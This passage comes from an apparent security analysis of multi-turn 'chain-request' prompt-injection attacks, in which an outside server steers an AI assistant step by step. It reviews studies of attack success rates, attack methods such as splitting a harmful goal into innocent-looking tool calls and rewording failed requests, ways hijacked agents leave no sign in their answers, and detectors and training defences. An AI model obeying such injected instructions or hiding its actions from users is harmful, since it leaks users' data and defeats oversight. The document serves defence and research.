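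Calling the model an accomplice may lead a company to look for the fault only in the model's training and replace one model with another. In Reprompt, Microsoft's product also accepted a prompt from a link, ran it in a signed-in session and checked only the first outgoing request for personal data. A different model with the same permissions might have refused more often, but those weaknesses in the product would have remained.

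### How a multi-turn jailbreak differs

Some jailbreaks also take several turns. In crescendo, a user starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards content the model's developers trained it to refuse, choosing each message based on the last answer. The user takes the place of the server's rule $S$ in the notation used earlier. From the model's side, this exchange may look much like a chain-request attack. Damianakis and Psounis classify crescendo as an appeal to earlier commitments, spread over turns.

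A jailbreak differs from a chain-request attack in who is asking and whose permissions the model uses. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who already has access to the model and reads its answers directly. The model does not open anyone else's mailbox, so it is not a confused deputy. In a chain-request attack, the attacker is outside the conversation and needs the model because it can reach what belongs to someone else.

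Chain-request attacks and multi-turn jailbreaks can overlap, since a server could use gradual persuasion to get a model to send something it would otherwise withhold. But jailbreak success rates are weak evidence of how often chain-request attacks succeed. They measure how often a model produces content that its developers tried to block, while a server may request only things that the assistant does for its user every day.

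## How often does step-by-step steering succeed?

Reprompt, ChatMate, Agent Commander, AgentForger and Unit 42's session smuggling all worked at least once, which proves that an outside party can steer a model through several turns. None of the researchers published a success rate, so readers can't tell whether an attack works once in fifty tries or nine times in ten.

Measuring the success rate properly would require many chains in which a server chooses each follow-up prompt based on the model's last answer, the model sees those prompts only in tool results, and the prompts ask for something worth stealing. Zhou and colleagues' experiments on wasted tokens come closest, because their servers reacted to each call. On the larger set of questions, the chain ran and the task succeeded 79% to 96% of the time. If those chains took all six calls, the models complied with each call at least 96%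 of the time on average, because a lower rate would have broken more chains. But the servers asked only for filler. Other studies involve riskier requests, but each lacks another part of this setup.

### Where the injected text appears in the tool loop

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested whether an injected instruction works better in an agent's first tool result than in a later one. (A ReAct agent alternates between written reasoning and tool calls.) Each of the 20 tasks, such as listing the week's meetings or summarising a financial report, had a planned sequence of three tool calls. In each trial, Rashidi added an instruction, such as one to email the data to an outsider, to one simulated tool result. The trial counted as a success if the attacker's target, such as the outsider's email address, appeared in a call to a tool that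 could act on it. The instruction was a fixed text, and no server replied to the agent afterwards.

These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with 20 trials at each position:

| Tool result with the instruction | Agent reached it | Agent obeyed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
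| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate is the chance that the agent reaches the instruction multiplied by the chance that it then obeys. For the first three positions this gives

$$0.90 \times 0.67 \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.35 \times 0.57 \approx 0.20, \qquad 0.35 \times 0.29 \approx 0.10$$

Most of the drop comes from the first factor, since the agent often answered the user after a single tool call and never saw anything placed in later results. No task needed a fourth or fifth call, so the zeros at the bottom of the table mostly reflect the choice of tasks. File tasks did not follow the downward trend, because an agent has to find a file before it can read it. The attack worked on three of the four file tasks when it was placed in the second result, and on two when it was placed in the first.

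The share of agents that obeyed once they had seen the instruction also fell, from 67% to 29% by the third position. Rashidi hypothesizes that harmless results build up a context in which a stray instruction looks irrelevant. The second and third positions each had only seven trials in which the agent saw the instruction, so one different outcome would change the rate at either position by 14 percentage points.

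For a chain-request, these results mainly concern the opening prompt, which an attacker does best to put in the first thing the agent reads. Once the model has contacted the server, the follow-up prompt will almost certainly enter its context, because the server's reply is the result of that call. The falling rate of compliance could still apply to later steps. But the earlier tool results in Rashidi's trials were harmless, whereas by the third step of a chain-request the model has already followed two of the attacker's instructions. The study did not test how that history affects compliance.

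### Wording, turn limits and a second model

Rashidi then kept the instruction in the first tool result and changed its wording. The instruction succeeded in 5 of 20 trials as a plain request, in 11 when it was presented as helpful to the user, in 12 when it claimed authority, and in 15 when it assigned the model a new role.

The paper reports that none of these differences is statistically significant, but it compared each version only with the one that claimed authority. The widest gap is between the plain request and the new role. If wording made no difference, the probability of a gap that wide would be about 0.4% by Fisher's exact test, which the paper uses for its other comparisons. The gap is still significant after correcting for all six possible pairs. Wording probably matters for this model, although each version had only one phrasing.

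Rewording a request can also make a failed attack work. The authority version failed at every position on two of the four deletion tasks. The new-role version succeeded on three of the four, so it must have worked on at least one of those two. A server may therefore succeed by rewording a failed request, provided the model contacts it again.

The limit on the number of turns made almost no difference. With limits of three, five and seven turns, the attack succeeded from the first position in 60%, 60% and 65% of trials. It succeeded in 20% from the second position and 10% from the third at every limit. (An overview chart in the paper gives 10% for the three-turn limit at the first position, which contradicts the full results.) Rashidi concludes that a turn limit is not a security control in this setting, but that conclusion doesn't carry over to chain-requests. The study's tasks needed at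 most three calls and the attack at most one more action, while in a chain-request every follow-up prompt uses another turn. A limit of three turns would have stopped an exchange like Reprompt's before the questions about private conversations.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, never followed the instruction in 100 trials. In 9 of the 20 trials at the first position, however, it called no tools and so never received the instruction. It received the instruction in the other 11 but never followed it. That is encouraging, but a model that follows the instruction 24% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of not following it in any of 11 trials. Rashidi also points out that a model that avoids its tools is safer partly because it is less useful as an agent.

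### Where the figure of 90% comes from

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) states that attacks made of individually harmless MCP tool calls succeed over 90% of the time against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The figure comes from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) and measures something narrower than the success of a whole chain.

In sequential tool attack chaining (STAC), the attacker splits a harmful goal into steps that each look reasonable on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and finally to delete all compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

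The team automated the attack in four stages:

1. A model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful.
2. It runs the calls in a simulated environment and repairs any that fail.
3. Another model writes user messages that would lead naturally to each harmless call. The messages and calls go into the agent's history as if the exchange had already taken place.
4. An attacking model asks the real agent for the last step. It has up to three tries and can reword its request after seeing how the agent responded.

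GPT-4.1 carried out the harmful step in 87.4% of 483 cases on the first try and in 93.4% within three tries. Across eight models, the average success rate within three tries was 91.2%, and the agents rarely refused.

The attacking model adapted as a server might, but only at the last step. Li and colleagues wrote the earlier steps into the history themselves, so those steps could not fail. The attacker also took the user's place, and knew every tool and all the data in the environment. They left indirect prompt injection to future work. GPT-4.1 was both the attacking model and the judge of success, and they did not check its judgments against human ones.

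In the experiment, an invented history of compliance made the attack succeed more often. On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single request for the same harmful step without that history succeeded 72.8% of the time. In a chain-request attack, the history would be real, but the model would have to produce it one step at a time.

Attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker knew less. In a smaller test on GPT-4.1 with real MCP servers, the attacking model saw only descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest. Across 32 tasks, the prepared chains succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an attacker that improvised without them. The 35.5% is therefore a better guide to MCP than the figure Narayan and colleagues quote. The test was also closer to an outside server's situation, although the attacker still typed as the user.

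Another figure that is easy to misread comes from MCPTox, a benchmark that, according to Narayan and colleagues, tested attacks on 45 real MCP servers and found a 72.8% success rate against OpenAI's o1-mini. MCPTox used poisoned tool descriptions, and no server had to react to what the model sent, so the 72.8% is not a success rate for a chain of replies. (The identical figure for single requests in STAC is a coincidence.)

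The table compares these measurements with an adapting server:

| Measurement | Models and trials | Success rate | Main difference from an adapting server that steals data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 6 models, 261 questions each | 79–96% | The server asks only for filler |
| Zhang and colleagues, server payload | 5 models, 750 trials in all | 57% | The agent carries out one order, and success also requires the infection to spread |
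| Rashidi, first position | GPT-4o-mini, 20 trials | 60% | One fixed instruction, with no server |
| Li and colleagues, simulated tools | 8 models, 483 cases each | 91% | The attacker is the user, and most of the history is invented |
| Li and colleagues, real MCP servers | GPT-4.1, 32 tasks | 35.5% | The attacker is the user |
| MCPTox | o1-mini, 45 servers | 72.8% | The instruction is in a tool description |

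### What newer models do

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini are old models by now, and newer ones resist injected instructions much better. The most detailed figures come from system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with their models. VentureBeat covered the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and VentureBeat later covered those for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, picked out the figures for Fable 5 in June:

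| Model | What the agent was doing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Programming | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Browsing the web | 50.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browsing the web | 31.5% |
| Mythos Preview | Browsing the web | 5.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | Programming, against adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Programming, against adaptive attacks | 0.41% |

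The browsing and screen figures are for models without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products. With those safeguards, the browsing rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5%, and when the model's extended reasoning was also switched off, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test environments. The table shows that the same model can be nearly immune in one setting and easy to hijack in another. It doesn't imply that Opus 4.8 is worse at programming safely than Opus 4.6, since the attacks may have been harder. The browsing rows are the most relevant here because a chain-request needs a model that opens web pages.

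Independent evidence on Opus 4.6 supports the same conclusion. Willison (2026) describes a test in which people emailed an OpenClaw agent running on that model and tried to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. But the agent had explicit rules against revealing credentials or obeying commands in emails, and the attackers wanted one particular secret. It would be harder to write such rules against a server whose first request is for the time of day.

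Testers disagree about whether each new model is an improvement. Anthropic reports in its system card that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan had also run a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote up with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British government testing institutes. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same card that the new model and its safeguards are less effective at blocking injections. These readings could both be correct, because Anthropic places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on some safety tests for agents, which means it does worse than one of those two models on those tests.

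Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also cautions that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

OpenAI's published scores are harder to compare with these. According to the security company NeuralTrust, in June 2026 OpenAI's then flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored a perfect 1.000 for injections that arrived through connectors but 0.910 for those that arrived through function calls, the general mechanism by which a model requests a tool. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 9% of the function-call attacks succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports that direct injections rarely worked, while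 those in tools and outside content worked more often.

These tests have tended to use attacks that OpenAI already knew. In its system card for GPT-5.2, an earlier model, OpenAI describes putting known injections in tool output and checking whether the model follows them. A fixed set of known attacks is a poor test of how a model handles a server that changes its approach. OpenAI has since written that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. It also wrote that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built and then used to train GPT-5.6.

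There is at least evidence that injection can succeed against Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark to have done so. The company sells security assessments, so it has a commercial interest in hard-to-stop attacks, but its claim also implies that other benchmarks failed against the model.

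None of these rates covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2, whose rates could be higher or lower than those of their predecessors.

### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. At the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$$

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. It reached 78.6% only by the 200th, so in about a fifth of the cases no attempt succeeded. With safeguards, an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 57.1% of cases. These two 200-attempt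 rates match 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests that the test had few scenarios.

STAC has the same pattern on a smaller scale. Averaged over the eight models, the attacker succeeded on the first try in 80.0% of cases, within two tries in 88.9% and within three in 91.2%. The second try succeeded in about 44% of the cases that had failed at first, and the third in about 21% of those still left. Later tries succeed less often because mostly harder cases remain. In a pilot test that allowed up to ten tries, the overall success rate barely rose after the third.

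Retries can still undo much of a safeguard's apparent benefit. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits before each tool call, which cut the attack's success rate on the first try from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third try, the rate rose to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without the instruction. A test with only one attempt would have shown a reduction of 29 percentage points, but the reduction was only 7 points after the attacker adapted and retried.

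When the team showed the attacking model the exact wording of the safeguard and told it to find a way around, its success rate after three tries fell by 7 to 10 points, depending on the safeguard. The model had stopped relying on the innocent-looking history and begun to argue against the safeguard, which gave the agent more reasons to refuse. An adapting server could become less successful for the same reason.

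Retries are easier for a server across many conversations than within one. Suppose that 10,000 assistants read a poisoned page and 0.5% of them follow the opening prompt. The attacker can expect 50 of them to make contact, whether or not the attempts are independent. If each then complies with 90% of follow-up prompts, about 33 will complete four more steps:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 0.9^4 \approx 33$$

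Most failed attempts fail at the opening prompt, and the server doesn't need to do anything about them. A success rate of 0.5% may be enough for a criminal who wants any 33 victims. Getting one particular person's files is much harder, unless that person's agent contacts the server on a timer, as in Agent Commander. In that case, even partial obedience can give the attacker many more chances.

### Have criminals used it?

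No confirmed criminal case among the attacks described so far involves an adapting server, although OpenAI does refer to real-world prompt injection attacks.

Real intruders have used parts of the method separately. The operators of SesameOp used an AI service as a control channel, but no language model carried out their orders. In 2025, Anthropic found that spies had steered an AI system over multiple turns by breaking their objectives into small, innocent-looking tasks. Li and colleagues cite this case as a precedent for their own attack, but the spies gave the model its tasks directly, so they did not have to hijack someone else's assistant through a web page or keep it coming back to their server.

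Criminals may also have little need for follow-up prompts yet, since simple theft doesn't require them.

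## Why is the exchange hard to detect?

The lack of confirmed criminal cases would be more reassuring if someone were well placed to notice one. A chain-request passes through several parties' systems, and most of them can see only part of it. The table assumes an assistant that runs on its provider's servers, as Copilot and ChatGPT do:

| Observer | Can see | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The visible conversation and the final answer | The requests and replies behind the answer |
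| Software on the user's device | The link, the prompt, and traffic between the device and the provider | Requests that the provider's servers send |
| Someone watching the user's network | Which services the device contacts, and the size and timing of encrypted messages | The text, and the provider's own requests |
| The AI provider | The whole context window, every tool call and every reply | What the user really wanted |
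| The user's employer | Whatever the provider's audit log includes | Everything else |
| The owner of a connected tool | Calls to that tool | The conversation, and calls to other tools |

An honest tool owner, such as an email service, receives a search request that the assistant has permission to make. If the tool is a malicious MCP server, its owner is the attacker.

An observer on the user's network sees the connection between the user and the chatbot, but the follow-up prompts travel between the chatbot and the attacker's server. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how the size and timing of packets can threaten the privacy of chatbot conversations even when they are encrypted, but this observer doesn't see the packets that carry the follow-up prompts.

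### Can software on the user's device catch it?

Varonis claims that client-side tools, which run on the user's device, cannot detect the theft in Reprompt because the real instructions arrive after the opening prompt. This is true of a tool that inspects only the opening prompt, which mentioned no data except the user's name. A strict filter could still have flagged the attack without identifying what data the attacker wanted, because the link told Copilot to send personal data to an unfamiliar site and obey the reply.

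Whether other client-side tools can detect the exchange depends more on which computer sends the requests than on when the instructions arrive, since a program that monitors traffic continuously could record later prompts too. Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains that in the 2025 attack on ChatGPT that began with an email about restructuring paperwork, the request carrying the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers. A company's web gateway, device monitoring and browser policies therefore had nothing to inspect. Reprompt probably worked the same way, since the exchange continued after the victim closed the tab.

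The claim doesn't hold for agents that run on the user's own computer, such as OpenClaw. When such an agent opens a page or runs a command, the traffic starts on the device, where security software can record it.

The provider is in the best position to detect the exchange, because its software carries out the tool calls and can log every request and reply. In a full log, Reprompt's five requests to one unfamiliar server would look strange, especially alongside the replies. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack. Radware's researchers had several failed versions before one worked. But attackers can test on their own accounts, where the victim's employer would never see the failures.

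Employers depend on the records the provider shares with them. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot records who used it and when, and which files and emails it opened. It also flags injections and jailbreak attempts that Microsoft's systems detected. The standard fields identify each message by a number and don't include its text, so an investigator could learn that Copilot read a document without learning what instruction it was following.

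Even these records have had gaps. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that in July 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without recording the access. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft knew about the flaw for months before fixing it and did not inform affected customers. Datadog Security Labs found a similar gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, where some changes to an agent's settings produced no log entry.

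### How often does the answer give the attack away?

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often a hijacked agent's final answer contained no sign of what it had done. They ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an injected task on each of four older models, in simulated banking, travel, workplace and Slack environments. GPT-4o judged whether each answer revealed the injected action, and the team compared its judgments with those of another model and with human labels. These are the results for the team's own attack, with no defence in place:

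| Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded with no sign in the answer | Share of successes with no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

An older attack hid its successes about as well as the new one, which the team designed to go unnoticed. Across the four models, 50% to 83% of the older attack's successes left no sign, a higher share than the new attack's on every model except Llama. The new attack still produced more hidden successes on the other three models because it succeeded more often. A third attack was far more visible, with only 8% of its successes on Llama leaving no sign.

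The study covered single exchanges and did not test a server that sends follow-up prompts. Lee and colleagues note that a user might discover an attack later in a longer conversation. Still, users who rely on the final answer would have missed about half or more of the successful attacks in the table.

### Why does each step look ordinary?

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, give an example in which every step is part of the agent's job. An agent was processing refunds when a tool's response included a false claim that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, and they matched. Three steps later it paid the customer another $3,612.59 and listed the payment in its report. To someone who saw only the payment, it would have looked like an ordinary refund.

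The same problem affects software that checks one piece of text at a time. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that released injection detectors, at their default settings, raised false alarms on a fifth of harmless tool outputs. One detector gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password update. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

### Can a detector recognise the whole sequence?

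*ChainWatch*, the July 2026 proposal by Narayan and colleagues, is meant to detect attacks made of harmless-looking steps. It would sit between an application and its MCP servers and convert each tool call into 20 numbers. The numbers describe the type of action, how sensitive its inputs are, where data is moving, the timing, and warning signs in the reply, such as commands or a changed tool definition.

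A hidden Markov model, a type of statistical model, would then assign each call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement or exfiltration. The assignment would depend on the call's numbers and on which stages tend to follow one another. Five rules would apply to the last ten calls. One would block a network call that carries sensitive data read within the previous five calls, and another would trigger a warning if a session jumped ahead by two or more stages.

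ChainWatch has no detection rate or false-alarm rate because nobody has built it. Narayan and colleagues found no suitable test data, so they traced five attack sequences from the research literature through the design on paper and assigned the values themselves. For the WhatsApp sequence, they report a critical alert, but the only rule they say would fire produces a warning. They also assume that attackers don't know the system's thresholds. An attacker who knew them could pace the attack to stay within them. Because ChainWatch monitors only MCP traffic, it would also miss an exchange like Reprompt's if the assistant used a built-in browsing tool.

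In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small model to read the log of a finished session and label each step as harmless, the point of injection, hijacked, or a resisted injection. It caught 93.2% of attacks in which the agent acted on the injected instruction only after some harmless steps, compared with 17.1% for a simpler detector that used surface features. It raised false alarms on 2.9% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. All the sessions were synthetic.

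Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) present evidence that such results may not carry over to real agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They built their own version of DriftNet, whose code was not public, and trained it on the same synthetic data. They scored it by how often it ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.998 on the synthetic data and 0.481 on AgentDojo, a different set of recorded agent sessions.

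One reason may be that the synthetic sessions contained accidental clues. The text "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training sessions and under 5% of attacked ones, so a detector could do well partly by checking for a date.

Abbasi and colleagues also point out that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in the evaluations they reviewed, whereas successful hijackings are probably rare in practice. If $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are hijacked, $D$ the share of hijacked sessions a detector flags, and $F$ the share of harmless sessions it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

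$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

One detector they tested flagged 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, that gives

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.771}{0.02 \times 0.771 + 0.98 \times 0.192} \approx 0.076$$

or about 12 false alarms for every real one.

### Does the action serve the user's task?

A task-alignment check compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for. Radware recommends this approach against attacks like ShadowLeak. One version, AlignmentCheck, shows a language model what the user asked for and what the agent has done, and has it judge whether the newest step serves some other goal. In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, it did not read the tool results, where the injected text was. It scored 0.93 on AgentDojo without any training on those sessions, but its alarms were still mostly false. The table applies its measured rates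 to 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are hijacked:

| Model running the check | Test sessions | Hijackings caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 18 | 170 | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Synthetic | 17 | 217 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 18 | 37 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Synthetic | 17 | 307 | 5% |

With Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo, an analyst would have to read about three of the check's alarms to find one real attack, which seems manageable. On the synthetic sessions, the check would produce about 18 alarms for each real attack. A company would therefore have to test the check on its own agents before relying on it.

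Task Shield, a similar check, runs before each tool call. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, it cut the success rate of their attack from 32–55% to 4–20%, depending on the model. But 74–96% of the attacks that still succeeded left no sign in the answer, so users were even less likely to notice them.

Liu and colleagues tested a check that uses the full history, including tool results. Before the agent sends information out or changes something, a language model traces where each part of the action came from, such as the amount and payee of a refund. The check blocks the action if two conditions are met. A source that an attacker could have written must have changed the action in a way the task doesn't justify, and that source must either have had no authority to direct the agent or have contradicted other evidence. Ordinary software confirms that the passages the model cites exist. Blocking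 every action influenced by a source that an attacker could have written would have stopped 84% to 100% of harmless actions, because agents need outside information to do their work.

The team tested this check on 479 attacks against Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, each paired with a harmless run of the same task. With Claude Sonnet 5, the check caught 86% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of harmless ones. With GPT-5.5, it caught 89% and wrongly blocked 22% in the Claude Code runs, and caught 68% and wrongly blocked 14% in the Codex runs. The attacker's text was fixed before each run and did not target the check, so these rates don't apply to a server that adapts.

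Task-alignment checks are weak against Reprompt because the opening prompt arrived as the user's own message. A check would have compared Copilot's actions with a request that the attacker had written, and sending the user's location to the server would have matched that request. The comparison is more useful in cases like agent session smuggling, where the original request came from the user and the other agent's questions strayed from it.

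### File checks and planted data

Persistent attacks leave evidence that can be inspected. Software can calculate a short code, called a fingerprint, from the contents of an agent's memory or configuration file, then check at each start whether the file still matches it. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not whether the change was malicious. Agents routinely update their own memory, so fingerprints are more informative for files that should rarely change, such as operating rules. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) restricts access to protected files and also checks outgoing data for patterns that look like secrets.

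Recording where each entry in an agent's memory came from helps. *AGATE* (2026) describes an agent that copies a forged approval from an untrusted document into its stored history, where a later task may treat it as genuine. AGATE accepts approvals only from the software that runs the agent, and ties each one to a session and an exact action. Its checks on where data came from also denied requests in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios.

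Defenders can also plant marker data, which has no legitimate use and so reveals a leak if it turns up elsewhere. Some marked documents contact their owner when opened outside the company. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that this often fails with AI services because they tend to strip active content before the model reads the text.

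A fake password works differently, because software can search the model's output for it. If the context window contains $m$ real passwords and $k$ fake ones, and an attacker takes one without being able to tell them apart, the chance of taking a fake is

$$\frac{k}{m+k}$$

With one real password and three fakes, that is 75%. But an attacker who extracts a password a few characters at a time may never produce a complete match.

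Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, addressed this by estimating how much secret information each answer revealed and adding up the estimates over the conversation. In 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations, the running total detected 90% of the slow leaks. A filter that judged each turn separately detected 12%, and fake passwords alone detected 6%. The running total blocked no harmless conversations.

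The running total took nine turns on average to detect a leak, and most of the attacks it missed were short and happened early. Reprompt needed only five requests. The system also examined the model's answers but not the inputs to its tool calls, where Reprompt put the stolen data. Chauhan and Revankar recommend checking those inputs too. Even then, fake passwords might not have exposed Reprompt, because its server requested information about the user and their conversations. An invented personal detail would have been a better marker, but Chauhan and Revankar did not test one.

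## What breaks the chain, and at what cost?

A detector that needs nine turns is too slow for an attack that takes five, so defense depends heavily on measures that stop the exchange even if nobody notices it. A chain-request continues only while the model can reach the attacker's server, follows the instructions in the replies, can carry them out and gets another turn. Defenders can remove any of these conditions, but most ways of doing so also take something away from ordinary users.

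### Contact with the server

Reprompt started with a prompt inside a link, and Copilot treated that prompt as the user's own words. Varonis advises vendors to treat pre-filled prompts as untrusted and to apply safety controls to them for the whole run. A product could, for example, wait for the user to press Enter, which adds one keystroke, or withhold private data while such a prompt runs.

The advice to users is weaker. Varonis tells them to click only on links from trusted sources, to read a pre-filled prompt before running it, and to close the session if the assistant behaves oddly. But Reprompt's link was genuine, its prompt ran immediately, and closing the tab did not end the exchange.

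Safer links don't help when the opening prompt is on a web page or in an email. In those cases, a provider can restrict which addresses the model may open, but OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many trusted sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so an attacker can sometimes route a request through one of them. Strict lists also produce frequent false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings.

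Under OpenAI's rule, ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if that exact address, not just the site, is already public. The crawler that finds public addresses has no access to conversations or accounts, so the addresses it finds are unlikely to contain the user's secrets. The same check covers images that load in the background.

This rule would have interfered with Reprompt at the first request, because the address contained the user's name. An attacker could instead publish an ordinary page, wait for the crawler to find it, and put instructions there. ChatGPT could read those instructions, but a second address containing the user's city would fail the check. The attacker could still learn a little by seeing which of several permitted addresses the model opened.

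The protection was slow to arrive. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023 and found little interest in fixing it. Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same problem, blocked outside images from loading in May 2023.

Anthropic documents a different rule for its fetch tool. Claude may open an address only if the user supplied it or it appeared in an earlier search or fetch result. A server can therefore lead the model from page to page, because each fetched page can supply the next address, but it can't have the model write new data into an address. Developers can also limit the tool to chosen domains, which would keep the model away from unknown servers but also prevent general browsing. This limit would not have stopped ZombAI if GitHub had been on the list.

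Address rules don't cover a malicious tool or agent that the user has already connected. Unit 42's research assistant got the chat history from the answers to its questions, and no web address was involved.

### Obedience to the replies

Many companies use a filter to classify incoming text as harmless or malicious before it reaches the model. OpenAI reports that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. A follow-up request for the time of day contains even less evidence of an attack for a filter to detect.

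Training the model to refuse is a more promising approach, but the training examples matter. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, rewrote 48 attacks from the AgentDojo tests. The attacker's goal, the tool and the position of the injected text stayed the same. The new wording made the goal look like part of the job and put several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. Attack success rates rose for all three defences:

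| Defence | Original wording | Harmful step delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, a specially trained model | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard, a filter on incoming text | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TSGuard, a check on each step | 8.3% | 54.2% |

A chain-request attack delays its harmful steps in the same way, since the server can start with trivial questions. But these rewritten attacks were single texts, with no server replying to the agent.

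The team's defence, CoDeL, trains an agent against attacks that change as it learns. A search program finds injections that work on the current agent, favouring those where the agent goes wrong late. The agent then trains on these failures and the search repeats. Refusing the attack and making progress on the user's task earn separate rewards, so an agent that abandons the task to stay safe loses points.

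Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, came closer to a chain-request. Their attacking model can inject text several times during one task, and it sees the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts before it writes the next injection. Training has three stages:

1. The attacking model learns from successful attacks by stronger models.
2. Attacker and agent train against each other, and also against frozen earlier versions of their opponent, so that neither forgets old tricks.
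3. The attackers challenge two stronger models. The agent learns from the cases where those models finished the task safely.

In the second stage, the agent scores 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing without being hijacked, and −1 for being hijacked, even if it also finishes the task.

Both methods cut attack success sharply, and the agents completed more of their tasks:

| Test | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Task done safely under attack, before | Task done safely under attack, after |
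|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeL, AgentDojo | 36.4% | 4.2% | 43.2% | 83.1% |
| CoER, 1,187 adaptive cases | 41.3% | 0.2% | 39.6% | 76.2% |
| CoER, outside test (AgentLAB) | 37.4% | 14.1% | 37.8% | 77.1% |

The last row, where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks, is the best guide to how CoER would do against an unfamiliar attacker. About one in seven of those attacks still worked. CoDeL also did worse against unfamiliar attacks that adapted to it, which succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time in two tests. Those rates were still lower than for any of the three older defences.

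The gains in CoER came from both sides of the training. In a separate comparison, the team varied the agent's starting point and the attacks that the stronger models faced in their demonstrations:

| Agent before the last stage | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Model trained against the attacker | 9.0% | 0.25% |

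Repeated attempts weakened the result somewhat. A single attempt succeeded 0.25% of the time, but when four trained attackers each made two attempts at every case, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases.

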